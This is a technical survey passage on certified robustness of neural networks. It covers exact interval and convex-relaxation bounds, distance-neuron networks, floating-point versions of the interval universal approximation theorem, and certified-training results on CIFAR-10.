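### Exact bounds in one variable

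The relaxations differ more clearly when the bounds have to be exact on every box, which IBP can achieve only for monotone piecewise linear functions of one variable. The 2023 paper by Baader and colleagues asks which of these functions have some finite ReLU network that a given relaxation analyses exactly:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
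| Interval | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly, slope 0 or slope 1 | yes | yes | left open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | left open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

Here "yes" means that every function in the class has such a network.

The absolute value, |x| = R(x) + R(−x), shows how linear bounds can improve on IBP. On [−1, 1], IBP gives [0, 2]. The triangle relaxation gives [0, 1], because its upper bounds on the two terms, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1.

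The same thing happens for every convex function, which can be written as a linear term plus ReLUs with positive weights, one for each kink. The triangle relaxation bounds each ReLU below by its graph and above by the chord joining the graph's two ends. Adding the terms gives the function itself as the lower bound and its chord as the upper bound. The chord and the function reach the same maximum, at one end of the box.

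DeepPoly is more sensitive to how the function is written. The formula −x + 2R(x) also equals |x|, and the triangle relaxation is exact on it too. With slope 0, however, DeepPoly's lower bound is −x, so its output on [−1, 1] is [−1, 1].

In general, each ReLU can open to the left or to the right of its kink, if the linear term is adjusted to match. For a function with ten kinks, this gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 networks, and the triangle relaxation is exact on all of them. Baader and colleagues prove that DeepPoly with slope 0 is exact on only one network with a single hidden layer and no linear term. They suggest that training with a tighter relaxation could benefit from this larger choice of networks, although it has often given worse results than training with intervals.

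### The maximum of two numbers

With two inputs, even the triangle relaxation fails on very simple functions. One example is max(x, y) = y + R(x − y) on the unit square. The ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 1], so the triangle's upper line is (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which reaches 3/2 at the corner (1, 1). The true maximum is 1, and IBP gives an upper bound of 2.

No other finite ReLU network avoids this problem on every box, by the theorem of Baader and colleagues that also ruled out an exact ReLU minimum. Their argument looks at a tiny part of the network's domain:

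1. A finite network is linear on finitely many regions. One can therefore find a point on the diagonal x = y, and a small square around it, where each ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal.
2. On this square, the formula b + w₁x + w₂y + α·R(x − y) can replace the whole network without loosening its triangle bounds.
3. The formula must equal max(x, y), which forces it to be y + R(x − y).
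4. If the square has sides of length s, the triangle's upper bound for this formula is too high by s/2, as in the example with s = 1.

The maximum is convex and never decreases in either input, so its exact range on a box can be found by evaluating it at the lowest and highest corners. The failure occurs even though this function is easy to analyse. It means that neither the triangle relaxation nor any other single-neuron relaxation can give exact bounds for the whole class of convex, monotone, piecewise linear functions of two variables.

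Like the non-invertibility theorem for IBP, this result excludes only δ = 0, so it is compatible with the universal theorem. The error s/2 shrinks with the square, and the proof sets no minimum size for the square. Since the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as IBP, the universal theorem guarantees that, for any δ > 0, there is a network whose triangle bounds for the maximum are within δ of the exact bounds on every box.

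### Relaxing several neurons together

Multi-neuron relaxations bound several neurons in a layer jointly. The most precise version for a single layer uses the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing every combination of inputs and outputs that the layer can produce. If a network has one hidden layer, its output is a linear function of these values, so the bounds are exact on every box. Such networks can compute all piecewise linear functions of one variable, but not all those of two variables, because their kinks run along entire straight lines. For example, they cannot compute a function whose graph is a pyramid in the middle of a square.

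In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show that a weak relaxation of this kind is enough to bound the maximum exactly. It constrains only one ReLU output per layer, but jointly with all of the layer's inputs. For y + R(x − y) on the unit square, it adds the constraint R(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, so the output is at most 1. The triangle relaxation misses this constraint because it bounds R(x − y) using x − y alone. The bounds are exact on every other box too, because the output is again a linear function of the values in the hull. Nesting the formula extends the method to the maximum of any number of inputs.

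For a network that someone has already chosen, the bounds can still be arbitrarily bad. Mao and colleagues give an example with the input box [−1, 1]² and two hidden values:

- u₁ = R(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5)
- u₂ = R(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5)

The input (−1, −1) gives the pair (u₁, u₂) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). No input gives their midpoint, (1, 1), but every convex set that contains both pairs also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. The true minimum of this output is 1, but its value at the midpoint is 0, so no layer-by-layer convex relaxation can prove a positive lower bound. Multiplying the output by 1,000 increases the error to 1,000.

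Relaxations that span several consecutive layers have the same weakness. If a relaxation spans any fixed fraction of the layers below 100%, one can separate the two halves of the example by inserting enough layers that copy their inputs. A hull over the entire network would be exact, but computing it amounts to solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues extend the result to the sigmoid and tanh, and formalised all their proofs in Lean.

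For any ReLU network and any given convex input region bounded by flat faces, there is an equivalent network on which the full layer-by-layer hull is exact. The new network clips the original's output at its true minimum and maximum, so building it requires knowing both values in advance. Finding them is the range problem, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

Mao and colleagues' theorem guarantees a network for one region fixed in advance, whereas the impossibility result for the maximum requires exact bounds on every box. They present the theorem's guarantee as something no single-neuron relaxation can achieve, but for one fixed box, clipping is enough even for IBP, as shown earlier. Multi-neuron relaxations do have an advantage for the maximum of two numbers, where one network gives exact bounds on every box. The theorem does not settle whether such a network exists for every piecewise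 linear function of several variables.

Branch and bound can make these relaxations complete. Mao and colleagues compare how many subproblems it needs to find the exact range. With a single-neuron relaxation, they count a subproblem as finished only when it has no unstable ReLUs. With the full layer-by-layer hull, a subproblem is finished once the values at every layer form a convex set, which can happen earlier. The hull therefore never needs more subproblems, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer subproblems and exponentially less time than DeepPoly.

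This comparison, however, is generally a poor guide to running time, because the hulls take a long time to compute for large networks. Practical verifiers also stop once their bounds prove the property, which usually happens well before the bounds are exact.

### Neurons that compute distances

A function is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm if its values at two points never differ by more than the l-infinity distance between the points. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) builds networks that have this property for any choice of weights. Each neuron computes

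‖z − w‖_∞ + b,

the largest coordinate difference between its input vector z and its weight vector w, plus a constant b. This is 1-Lipschitz, and so is any composition of layers made of such neurons.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) explains that certification then requires only one ordinary evaluation of the network. The margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score. A perturbation of size ε changes each score by at most ε, so it lowers the margin by at most 2ε. The input is therefore certified if the margin exceeds 2ε.

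These networks can pass the earlier test with the points −2, 0 and 2, which no ReLU network passes under interval analysis. Let the scores be

- −|x| for label 1,
- −min(|x + 2|, |x − 2|) for label −1.

At each of the three points, the correct class scores 0 and the other class scores −2. This margin of 2 certifies every radius below 1, as the test requires.

Two layers of distance neurons compute these scores exactly on [−3, 3]. The first layer computes z = (|x + 2|, |x|, |x − 2|). In the second layer, the neuron ‖z − (10, 0, 10)‖_∞ − 10 gives the score for label −1, and ‖z − (0, 10, 0)‖_∞ − 10 gives the score for label 1.

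The construction works for any finite set of labelled images, with one first-layer neuron per image. It certifies each image at every radius below half the distance to the nearest image with a different label, so the impossibility result of Mirman and colleagues no longer applies. However, the network is just a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the closest stored one, and it may be inaccurate on new images.

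Distance networks also have a universal approximation theorem of their own, which *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* proves for 1-Lipschitz functions on a bounded domain. A sum of bumps would break the Lipschitz property, so the proof takes the maximum of many pyramids. Place a pyramid of slope 1 at each grid point xᵢ, with its peak at the height of f:

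f̃(x) = maxᵢ [f(xᵢ) − ‖x − xᵢ‖_∞].

No pyramid rises above f, because f cannot fall faster than slope 1. If every point is within distance s of a grid point, f̃ is at most 2s below f.

Restricting networks to 1-Lipschitz functions matters little for classification when the scores are Lipschitz with some larger constant L. Dividing all the scores by L makes them 1-Lipschitz without changing the predictions, though it also divides the margins by L.

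The limit on size remains, because the earlier pyramid functions, some of which need networks of at least 2ᵐ bits, are 1-Lipschitz.

The certificate is also much weaker than an interval approximation. Around an input x₀ it always gives the range from g(x₀) − ε to g(x₀) + ε, even if the score g is constant. For the whole unit cube, the range extends 1/2 above and below the value of g at the centre.

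### Why ordinary Lipschitz networks do worse

A network with ordinary neurons is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm if the absolute values of each neuron's weights sum to at most 1 and the activation has slope at most 1. The margin certificate then applies to it. However, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that such networks perform poorly even on logical AND and OR.

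AND on d bits is true only for the all-ones vector. Any two different bit vectors are at distance 1, so a robust classifier can have a radius of up to 1/2. The function min(x₁, …, x_d) achieves this with a threshold at 1/2. For an ordinary Lipschitz network, suppose we flip each bit of the all-ones vector in turn and add up the d absolute changes in a neuron's value. For an input neuron the total is 1, since only one flip affects it. A weighted sum whose absolute weights add up to at most 1 cannot increase the total, and neither can an activation with slope at most 1. The total at the output is therefore also at most 1, so at least one flip changes the output by no more than 1/d. This limits the certified radius for AND to at most 1/(2d). With 3,072 inputs, that is 1/6,144 instead of 1/2.

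A single distance neuron solves the same problem. On the unit cube, ‖x − (1, …, 1)‖_∞ equals 1 − min(x₁, …, x_d), which is 0 for the all-ones vector and 1 for every other bit vector.

Activations that sort their inputs also avoid the problem, because sorting gives the minimum directly. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (Cohen, Huster and Cohen, 2019) proves that three layers are enough to approximate any Lipschitz function if the activation, FullSort, sorts all the values in a layer. The MaxMin activation takes less computation because it sorts values only in pairs. It can still compute AND in about log₂ d rounds of pairwise minima, but *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* proves that some other Boolean functions require depth at least proportional to d. MaxMin networks of any fixed depth are therefore not universal approximators,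 even of Lipschitz functions.

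## Does the theorem hold in floating-point arithmetic?

A stronger form of the interval theorem holds for networks that compute in floating-point arithmetic. Hwang and colleagues prove that for every target function there is a network whose interval output equals the true range of the rounded target on every box, with no tolerance δ. This doesn't follow from the earlier proofs because they assume exact real arithmetic, while a computer rounds the result of almost every operation.

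### Rounding

A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent from a limited range. A toy format with three significant digits and exponents from −1 to 2 contains only 39 numbers. The positive ones are the multiples of 1/8 up to 1, the multiples of 1/4 from 1 to 2, the multiples of 1/2 from 2 to 4, and the integers from 4 to 7. The common 32-bit format, float32, has 24 significant binary digits.

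After each operation, the computer replaces the exact result with the nearest number in the format. If two numbers are equally near, it takes the one whose last significant digit is 0. Let ⊕ and ⊖ stand for addition and subtraction with this rounding. In the toy format, 4 + 0.5 lies halfway between 4 and 5, which are 100 and 101 in binary, so 4 ⊕ 0.5 = 4. A result too large for the format overflows to infinity.

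Rounding makes the order of addition matter. In the toy format, (4 ⊕ 0.5) ⊕ 0.5 = 4, but 4 ⊕ (0.5 ⊕ 0.5) = 5. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in the 64-bit format, where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 if the computer rounds down and works from left to right.

### Proofs that rounding invalidates

Suppose a network computes x + 4 − 4 from left to right on the input x = 0.5. Exact interval arithmetic returns [0.5, 0.5], which proves that the output is above 0.25. In the toy format, the program returns 0, so the proof holds for the network over the real numbers but not for the program.

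Interval software usually accounts for rounding error by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In the example, this gives [4, 5] after the addition and [0, 1] after the subtraction, which contains both the exact value and the computed one. But this protection depends on the order of the operations. For (4 − 4) + 0.5, the same method returns [0.5, 0.5], which does not contain the 0 that the program computes when it does the addition first. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that bounding the full-precision network is therefore the wrong goal for a verifier.

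Floating-point errors can be exploited. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) efficiently searches for inputs that violate a complete verifier's robustness claims about a pretrained network. It also constructs networks on which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results.

Hwang and colleagues want bounds on the floating-point program, so their interval analysis rounds to the nearest floating-point number, as the program does. This is sound for the program because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. In the example, the analysis returns [0, 0], which is correct for the program but not for the network over the real numbers.

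### The theorem

The theorem covers formats with E exponent bits and M + 1 significant digits, where E ≥ 5 and 3 ≤ M ≤ 2^(E−1). These include the standard 16-, 32- and 64-bit formats and bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. The network adds the terms of each sum from left to right.

Let f be any real-valued function of d real numbers, continuous or not, and let f̂ be the function that rounds its values to the format. The theorem gives a network N such that, for every box B of floating-point inputs in [−1, 1]ᵈ,

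N#(B) = [min f̂, max f̂],

where the minimum and maximum are over the floating-point inputs in B. On a single point, this means that N(x) = f̂(x). What f does between neighbouring floating-point inputs is irrelevant, because the program can never receive such an input.

The activation has to meet three conditions:

- It returns exactly 0 at some input and a value K of moderate size at another (between about 2^(−M−2) and 5/4 in absolute value). At inputs between these two, its values stay between 0 and K.
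- It has a threshold, meaning two neighbouring numbers η and η⁺ at which its values differ. If it is higher at η⁺, its values to the left of η never exceed the value at η, and its values to the right of η⁺ never fall below the value at η⁺. If it is lower at η⁺, the reverse holds.
- It does not change too steeply away from the threshold. In float16, the standard 16-bit format, a slope of up to 12.8 is allowed, and in float32 the limit is about 6.65 × 10³⁴.

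ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, ELU, softplus, sigmoid, tanh and Mish (a smooth function similar to GELU) all qualify if the software rounds the exact value to the nearest floating-point number. The sigmoid is never 0 over the real numbers, but it rounds to 0 for very negative inputs. GELU's dip below zero, which broke the real-number proof, is not a problem here because its values in the dip are still below the value at the threshold.

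The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With the ReLU, the theorem also holds for two common 8-bit formats that fall outside them.

### Why the earlier networks do not carry over

Rounding the weights of a network from the real-number proofs is not enough to make it work in floating-point arithmetic. For example, Baader and colleagues' formula for the minimum of two numbers fails in the toy format for x = 4 and y = 0.5. Since 4 ⊕ 0.5 = 4 and 4 ⊖ 0.5 = 3.5, the formula returns (4 − 3.5)/2 = 0.25 instead of 0.5. Hwang and colleagues make the same point with x = 1 and y = 2^(−M−1). They report a result of 0, although their rounding rule gives y/2. Both values are wrong, since the minimum is y.

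The construction of Wang and colleagues can also overflow. The earlier softsign example needed a weight of 120,980, which exceeds the float16 maximum of 65,504.

### A step made by rounding

Hwang and colleagues use rounding to build their network. The toy format shows how this can work. For x in [0, 1], consider

(x ⊕ 4) ⊖ 4.

If x is at most 0.5, the addition rounds to 4 and the result is 0; otherwise it rounds to 5 and the result is 1. Two additions therefore compute an exact step function. Interval analysis is also exact on this function, returning [0, 0] on [0, 0.5], [1, 1] on [0.625, 1], and [0, 1] on any box that contains both 0.5 and 0.625.

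A network can use the identity as its activation because rounding lets it compute steps, whereas over the real numbers it would be affine. Conversely, some functions that are squashable over the real numbers fail in floating-point arithmetic, such as one that is constant over the whole range of the format and rises only beyond it. A network with this activation and at least one hidden layer gives the same output for 0 and the smallest positive floating-point number.

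For a general activation, Hwang and colleagues build a step at each floating-point number z in [−1, 1]:

1. A linear map sends all numbers up to z to one side of the threshold and all larger numbers to the other side.
2. The network then repeatedly applies the activation and a linear map, which together at least halve the distances to the threshold values on each side. Once the numbers are close enough, rounding makes them all exactly η on one side and exactly η⁺ on the other.
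3. Another linear map sends η and η⁺ to the inputs at which the activation returns 0 and K.

Over the real numbers, repetition only brings values close to the two levels of a step. In floating-point arithmetic, rounding removes the remaining error.

### From steps to the whole function

To build an indicator for one side [a, b] of a box, the network adds a step that is on for x ≥ a and a step that is on for x ≤ b. Another step checks that both are on. The indicator for the whole box uses the same method to check that all d coordinates are inside.

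Rounding interferes with this last check when there are many inputs. In float16, 2,048 ⊕ 1 = 2,048, so a network cannot count the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image by adding 1 for each. Hwang and colleagues therefore combine the coordinates in groups, using more layers.

The proof then builds an indicator for an arbitrary set S of floating-point inputs. As in the ReLU construction, the network adds the indicators of all boxes contained in S and then applies another step. The sum may have very many terms, but it does not overflow if the weights are such that rounding eventually absorbs further terms, as in 4 ⊕ 0.5 = 4.

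Finally, the network adds slices, as in the real-number proof, but uses one slice for each step between neighbouring floating-point values. For a non-negative target with possible values 0 = z₀ < z₁ < z₂ < …, slice i is on wherever f̂ ≥ zᵢ and adds roughly zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁. The slice heights don't have to be exact, because rounding corrects the sum after each addition. In the toy format, for example, 4 plus any number strictly between 0.5 and 1.5 gives 5.

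If f̂ ranges from zₚ to zₛ on a box, the bounds on the slices add up to exactly [zₚ, zₛ], because the slices rise and fall together, as they did over the real numbers. Hwang and colleagues have implemented the construction in Python.

### Why the bounds can be exact

In the real-number construction, each slice network rises from 0 to 1 over an interval, and its bounds can be loose on a box that ends inside that interval. In floating-point arithmetic, no other inputs lie between neighbouring numbers, so each slice can step from 0 to 1 between two neighbours and have exact bounds on every box.

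Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference between the real and floating-point results to the size of the domain. The real cube contains uncountably many points, but float32 has only about 2.1 billion numbers in [−1, 1], so a floating-point network has to match only finitely many boxes. The floating-point theorem covers |x| and max(x, y), although over the real numbers no finite ReLU network has exact interval bounds for either function on every box.

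The three-point example shows how the obstacle disappears in floating-point arithmetic, though Hwang and colleagues do not work through it. Over the real numbers, no single ReLU network is certified on the middle point at every radius below 1. In float32, the largest radius below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, and a network certified at that radius is certified at all smaller ones. By the earlier formula, which assumes exact arithmetic, a weight s above 2²³ (about 8.4 million) is enough. The impossibility theorems still hold for real arithmetic, but they do not limit what interval analysis can certify about floating-point programs.

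### Robust classifiers and programs without branches

Hwang and colleagues show that for any classifier on the floating-point inputs in [−1, 1]ᵈ that is robust at some radius on a set of inputs, there is a network that predicts the same classes on that set, and interval analysis certifies the robustness of each of these predictions.

The proof is simpler in floating-point arithmetic than over the real numbers because the target function can be discontinuous. For each class, the target is 1 on the perturbation boxes that belong to that class and 0 on the others, so the interval output on each box is a single vector such as (0, 1, 0). The proof needs no positive margin, and the discontinuity that invalidated the real-number proof for several classes does not affect this one.

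A second corollary concerns straight-line programs, which are fixed lists of operations without branches or loops. Hwang and colleagues prove that if a program halts on all finite floating-point inputs and returns finite or infinite numbers, then a straight-line program using only ⊕, rounded multiplication and constants computes the same function. For instance, the step (x ⊕ 4) ⊖ 4 replaces the instruction "return 1 if x is above 0.5, otherwise 0". Interval analysis of the straight-line program also returns the function's exact range on every box of finite inputs. The result does not extend to infinite inputs, because adding to infinity or multiplying it never gives a finite number.

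### Other orders of addition and inexact activations

Related papers study the values that floating-point networks compute at single points, without interval bounds. *Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) covers two activation functions, and *Floating-Point Neural Networks Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to many more.

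Both papers assume a fixed left-to-right order of addition, but graphics processors often use other orders. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* that, for any given order, four layers are enough to represent every function on a wide range of inputs. The network may depend on the order, so the result does not guarantee that the same network will represent the function on hardware that adds in a different order.

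They also allow activations that software computes inexactly, with errors of up to ten times the gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers. This matters in practice because they measured errors of up to nine times that gap for GELU in float32.

Some activations still fail, including the cosine when the domain contains large inputs (up to 8,192 in float16). The first layer has to distinguish every pair of inputs, but with the cosine it cannot distinguish 0 from the smallest positive number on such a domain. Doing so requires a large weight, which would overflow on the large inputs. A smaller weight can send the two inputs to different numbers only near zero, where the cosine rounds to 1 for both. This does not rule out the cosine on [−1, 1], the domain of the interval theorem.

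*TorchLean* proves in Lean that interval evaluation is sound for a small class of ReLU networks, but it does not fully formalise the interval theorem.

### Size and hardness

The networks are still huge in floating-point arithmetic. Float16 has 30,721 numbers in [−1, 1], so 784 coordinates give about 10³⁵¹⁸ possible inputs, and a target can be 0 or 1 at each independently. By the same counting argument as for the pyramids, some targets need networks that take at least 10³⁵¹⁸ bits to write down, even without interval bounds. The construction is larger still, because it uses an indicator for every box.

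Much better limits are known for depth and width. Park, Park and Hwang, in *On Minimum Depth and Width of Floating-Point Neural Networks*, show that ReLU networks need exactly three layers to represent all functions of d floating-point inputs. If the depth is unrestricted, the minimum width is between 2d and 2d + 4. These results concern values at single points. The counting argument still applies to them, since a network with few layers can be extremely wide and a narrow one extremely deep.

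Hwang and colleagues suggest that theorems tailored to zonotopes or polyhedra might give more compact networks. They also state that their theorem applies directly to these relaxations because zonotopes and polyhedra are more precise than intervals. This premise is false, and it also appears in the real-number papers.

Constructing the networks remains hard in floating-point arithmetic, though the paper does not discuss this. A floating-point ReLU network can map each input to exactly 0 or 1 with a step function and then evaluate a 3SAT formula. On zeros and ones, R(x + y − 1) computes AND and 1 − R(1 − x − y) computes OR, without rounding errors. Converting such networks into ones with exact interval bounds is therefore NP-hard, by the same argument as over the real numbers.

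## Why do trained networks fall short of what the theorem allows?

Certified training uses gradient descent to search networks of ordinary size for one with tight bounds. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the highest share of test images certified for a ReLU network rose from 32.04% in 2018 to 35.84% in 2026, although the interval theorem does not impose a limit at this level. Progress at the smaller radius of 2/255 has been much faster.

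### Training with interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues train on a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the loss on the worst-case scores computed by IBP. They gradually raise the radius ε and the weight of the worst-case loss until ε reaches its target and the two losses have equal weight.

On a box of radius ε, a linear classifier's score w·x + b can fall by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss therefore penalises large weights, and the penalty grows with ε. In a deep network, every layer multiplies the interval widths by its absolute weights, so the penalty applies to all layers.

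The radius ε has to grow slowly because an untrained network has very wide bounds. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with 13 points in the unit square and a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. The interval bounds around one of the points start far wider than the set of true outputs and tighten during training. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original method needed hundreds of passes through the training data to raise ε. Shi and colleagues shortened this in 2021 by starting from smaller random weights, which keep the bounds from exploding, and by adding normalisation layers.

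IBP adds a modest amount of computation to training. On a small network for handwritten digits, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per pass through the data for ordinary training and 3.5 seconds for IBP. Adversarial training, which trains on perturbed images found by an attack, took 8.5 seconds. An earlier certified method by Wong and colleagues, based on a tighter relaxation, took two minutes.

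For a network trained at 8/255, IBP alone certified 31.56% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and the much slower exact solver raised this only to 32.04%. At 2/255 the solver raised the figure more, from 44.12% to 50.02%.

### Certified accuracy since 2018

As noted earlier, the 2018 network for radius 8/255 misclassified about half of the unperturbed images. Most later methods try to recover some of this lost accuracy by weakening the interval loss and combining it with adversarial training:

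- SABR propagates a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole perturbation box.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first layers and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the loss on an adversarial example.

Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, whose loss pulls the new network's last hidden layer towards the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* presents AD-CERT, which trains the new network to give an attacked image the class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one.

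The table lists CIFAR-10 results as standard accuracy / certified accuracy, in percent. Every method except SortNet uses a seven-layer convolutional ReLU network. SortNet is a specialised architecture that, like the distance networks discussed earlier, is 1-Lipschitz in the l-infinity norm.

| Method | Source | Radius 2/255 | Radius 8/255 | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | α,β-CROWN |
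| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | α,β-CROWN |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | α,β-CROWN |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | α,β-CROWN |
| CC-Dist (mean of six runs) | De Palma | 81.59 / 64.43 | 55.18 / 35.05 | OVAL |
| AD-CERT | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | α,β-CROWN |
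| SortNet | *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | Lipschitz margin |

OVAL, like α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image and De Palma 600.

At 2/255, AD-CERT certifies 15 points more than the 2018 IBP network of Gowal and colleagues, but much of the certified accuracy now depends on the verifier rather than on interval bounds. Kaulen and colleagues quote results for an MTL-IBP network with 80.11% standard accuracy, where the incomplete verifier CROWN certified 51.35% of the test images and complete verification by branch and bound certified 63.24%. For the corresponding network at 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%, so branch and bound added less than a point.

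At a radius of 8/255, the differences between ReLU methods are about as large as the noise. De Palma's 95% confidence interval for the certified accuracy of CC-Dist is 35.05 ± 0.50. The AD-CERT paper reports 35.84% for its method in its main comparison and 35.60% in a second comparison at the same radius.

Tuning accounts for some of the progress that earlier papers credited to new methods. *CTBENCH* (2024) tuned all methods systematically and found that the advantage of recent algorithms over older ones shrank considerably. Kaulen and colleagues searched for the whole range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy, with 300 training runs per method on each benchmark. At 8/255, plain IBP was still among the best methods for someone who prefers higher standard accuracy.

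Published results are also somewhat too high because researchers commonly choose the training settings that score best on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their results in the table, for comparability. When they instead chose the settings using held-out training images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method.

### How tight bounds restrict the weights

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains the loss of standard accuracy by measuring how precise the bounds are. It defines tightness as the width of the smallest box around the true outputs divided by the width of the box that IBP returns. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means its bounds are too wide to be of much use.

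They first study networks without activations, where both widths have simple formulas. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input box of radius ε, the radii are

- |W₂W₁|·ε for the smallest box (with ε as a vector),
- |W₂|·|W₁|·ε for IBP.

The first formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms with opposite signs can cancel. The second takes absolute values first, so nothing cancels.

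For example, let a network have hidden values u = 2x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ + 2x₂, and outputs y₁ = (u + v)/3 = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = u − v = x₁ − x₂. If both inputs lie in [−1, 1], the true range of each output is [−2, 2]. IBP gives [−3, 3] for both u and v, so it returns [−2, 2] for y₁ but [−6, 6] for y₂. The tightness is 1 for y₁ and 1/3 for y₂.

Mao and colleagues prove that IBP is exact on such a network if and only if, for each input and each output, all paths between them through the hidden neurons contribute with the same sign. The example violates this condition because x₁ contributes +2 to y₂ through u and −1 through v.

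When no weight is zero, this condition severely limits what the network can compute. If two outputs respond in the same direction to one input, every hidden neuron must affect both outputs in the same direction, so they must also respond in the same direction to every other input. The functions x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both increase with x₁ but respond in opposite directions to x₂, so no network of this kind can compute both with exact bounds, however many hidden neurons it has. With d inputs and d outputs, there are d² signs describing how each output responds to each input, and only 2d − 1 of them can be chosen freely, which is 19 out of 100 for d = 10.

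Setting some weights to zero avoids the restriction. With the hidden values u = x₁ and v = x₂, the same two outputs have exact bounds. The restriction therefore applies to networks whose outputs share densely connected features, as they do in most trained networks.

Random weights give very loose bounds because positive and negative paths cancel almost completely. Mao and colleagues prove that tightness at the start of training falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. For independent Gaussian weights and layers of n neurons, each layer after the first multiplies the tightness by about 1.25/√n. With 100 neurons per layer, the tightness is about 1/8 for two layers and about four in a million for seven.

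For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure tightness locally. In a small enough box around an input, no ReLU switches between zero and active, so the network is linear there and the same comparison applies. They report that IBP training raises this tightness until the bounds are almost exact. Adversarial training and other methods without interval bounds barely raise it, and give higher standard accuracy but worse certified robustness. SABR and similar methods fall in between, depending on how large a box they propagate, and achieve better results than plain IBP, so high tightness is not generally necessary for robustness.

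AD-CERT shows a similar effect when it varies the weight of its interval loss between 0.05 and 0.0005 on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. Standard accuracy rises as the weight falls. Certified accuracy also rises at first, because the network classifies more images correctly, but then drops sharply when the bounds become too loose for the verifier.

These restrictions do not conflict with the interval theorem. Tightness is a ratio, while the theorem's tolerance δ is absolute, so a δ-interval approximation can have a tightness close to 0 on very small boxes. The theorem also allows any number of neurons, whereas a network that must share a limited number of features among ten classes has far fewer ways to avoid cancellation.

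Widening a network with random weights loosens its bounds, but Mao and colleagues found that wider networks reached higher certified accuracy after training, while deeper ones did not. They attribute this to layers that reduce the number of dimensions, where box bounds necessarily lose precision.

### Why tighter relaxations can train worse

Training with a tighter relaxation often works worse than training with IBP, even though IBP restricts the network so heavily. At 8/255, Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% of the CIFAR-10 test images with IBP, compared with 21.78% for the best earlier result. Their IBP results were worse than those from Wong and colleagues' tighter relaxation on only one benchmark, CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

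*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to two properties of the bounds as functions of the weights. The bounds can be discontinuous, so a tiny change in the weights makes them jump, or highly sensitive, so a small change in the weights shifts them a lot. Either property makes gradient descent unreliable, because the gradient at the current weights is then a poor predictor of the loss a short step away.

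CROWN's adaptive choice of the lower line for a ReLU causes jumps in its bounds. If the ReLU's input lies in [−1.01, 1], CROWN uses the line y = 0, and the lower bound on the output is 0. If the input lies in [−1, 1.01], it uses y = x, and the lower bound is −1. Shifting the interval by 0.01 changes the bound by 1. IBP's lower bound is 0 in both cases.

These problems appeared in experiments on networks that classify handwritten digits. CROWN had more discontinuities than the other relaxations on an ordinarily trained network. HBox, the hybrid of boxes and zonotopes, was discontinuous early in certified training, when many ReLUs were switching between stable and unstable, and became more continuous later. Zonotope bounds were continuous but highly sensitive from early in training, and the paper attributes their poor results to this sensitivity.

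*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* proposes replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to them. Averaging smooths each jump into a slope that gradient descent can follow, but estimating the average takes extra computation. If this makes tight relaxations trainable, the obstacle was the optimisation rather than the relaxations themselves. However, the leading ReLU methods of 2026 still use interval bounds in their losses.

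The paradox also depends on the radius. In the table, CROWN-IBP, which uses CROWN for the final bounds, certifies 5 points more than plain IBP at 2/255 and about 1 point less at 8/255.

### When IBP training provably succeeds

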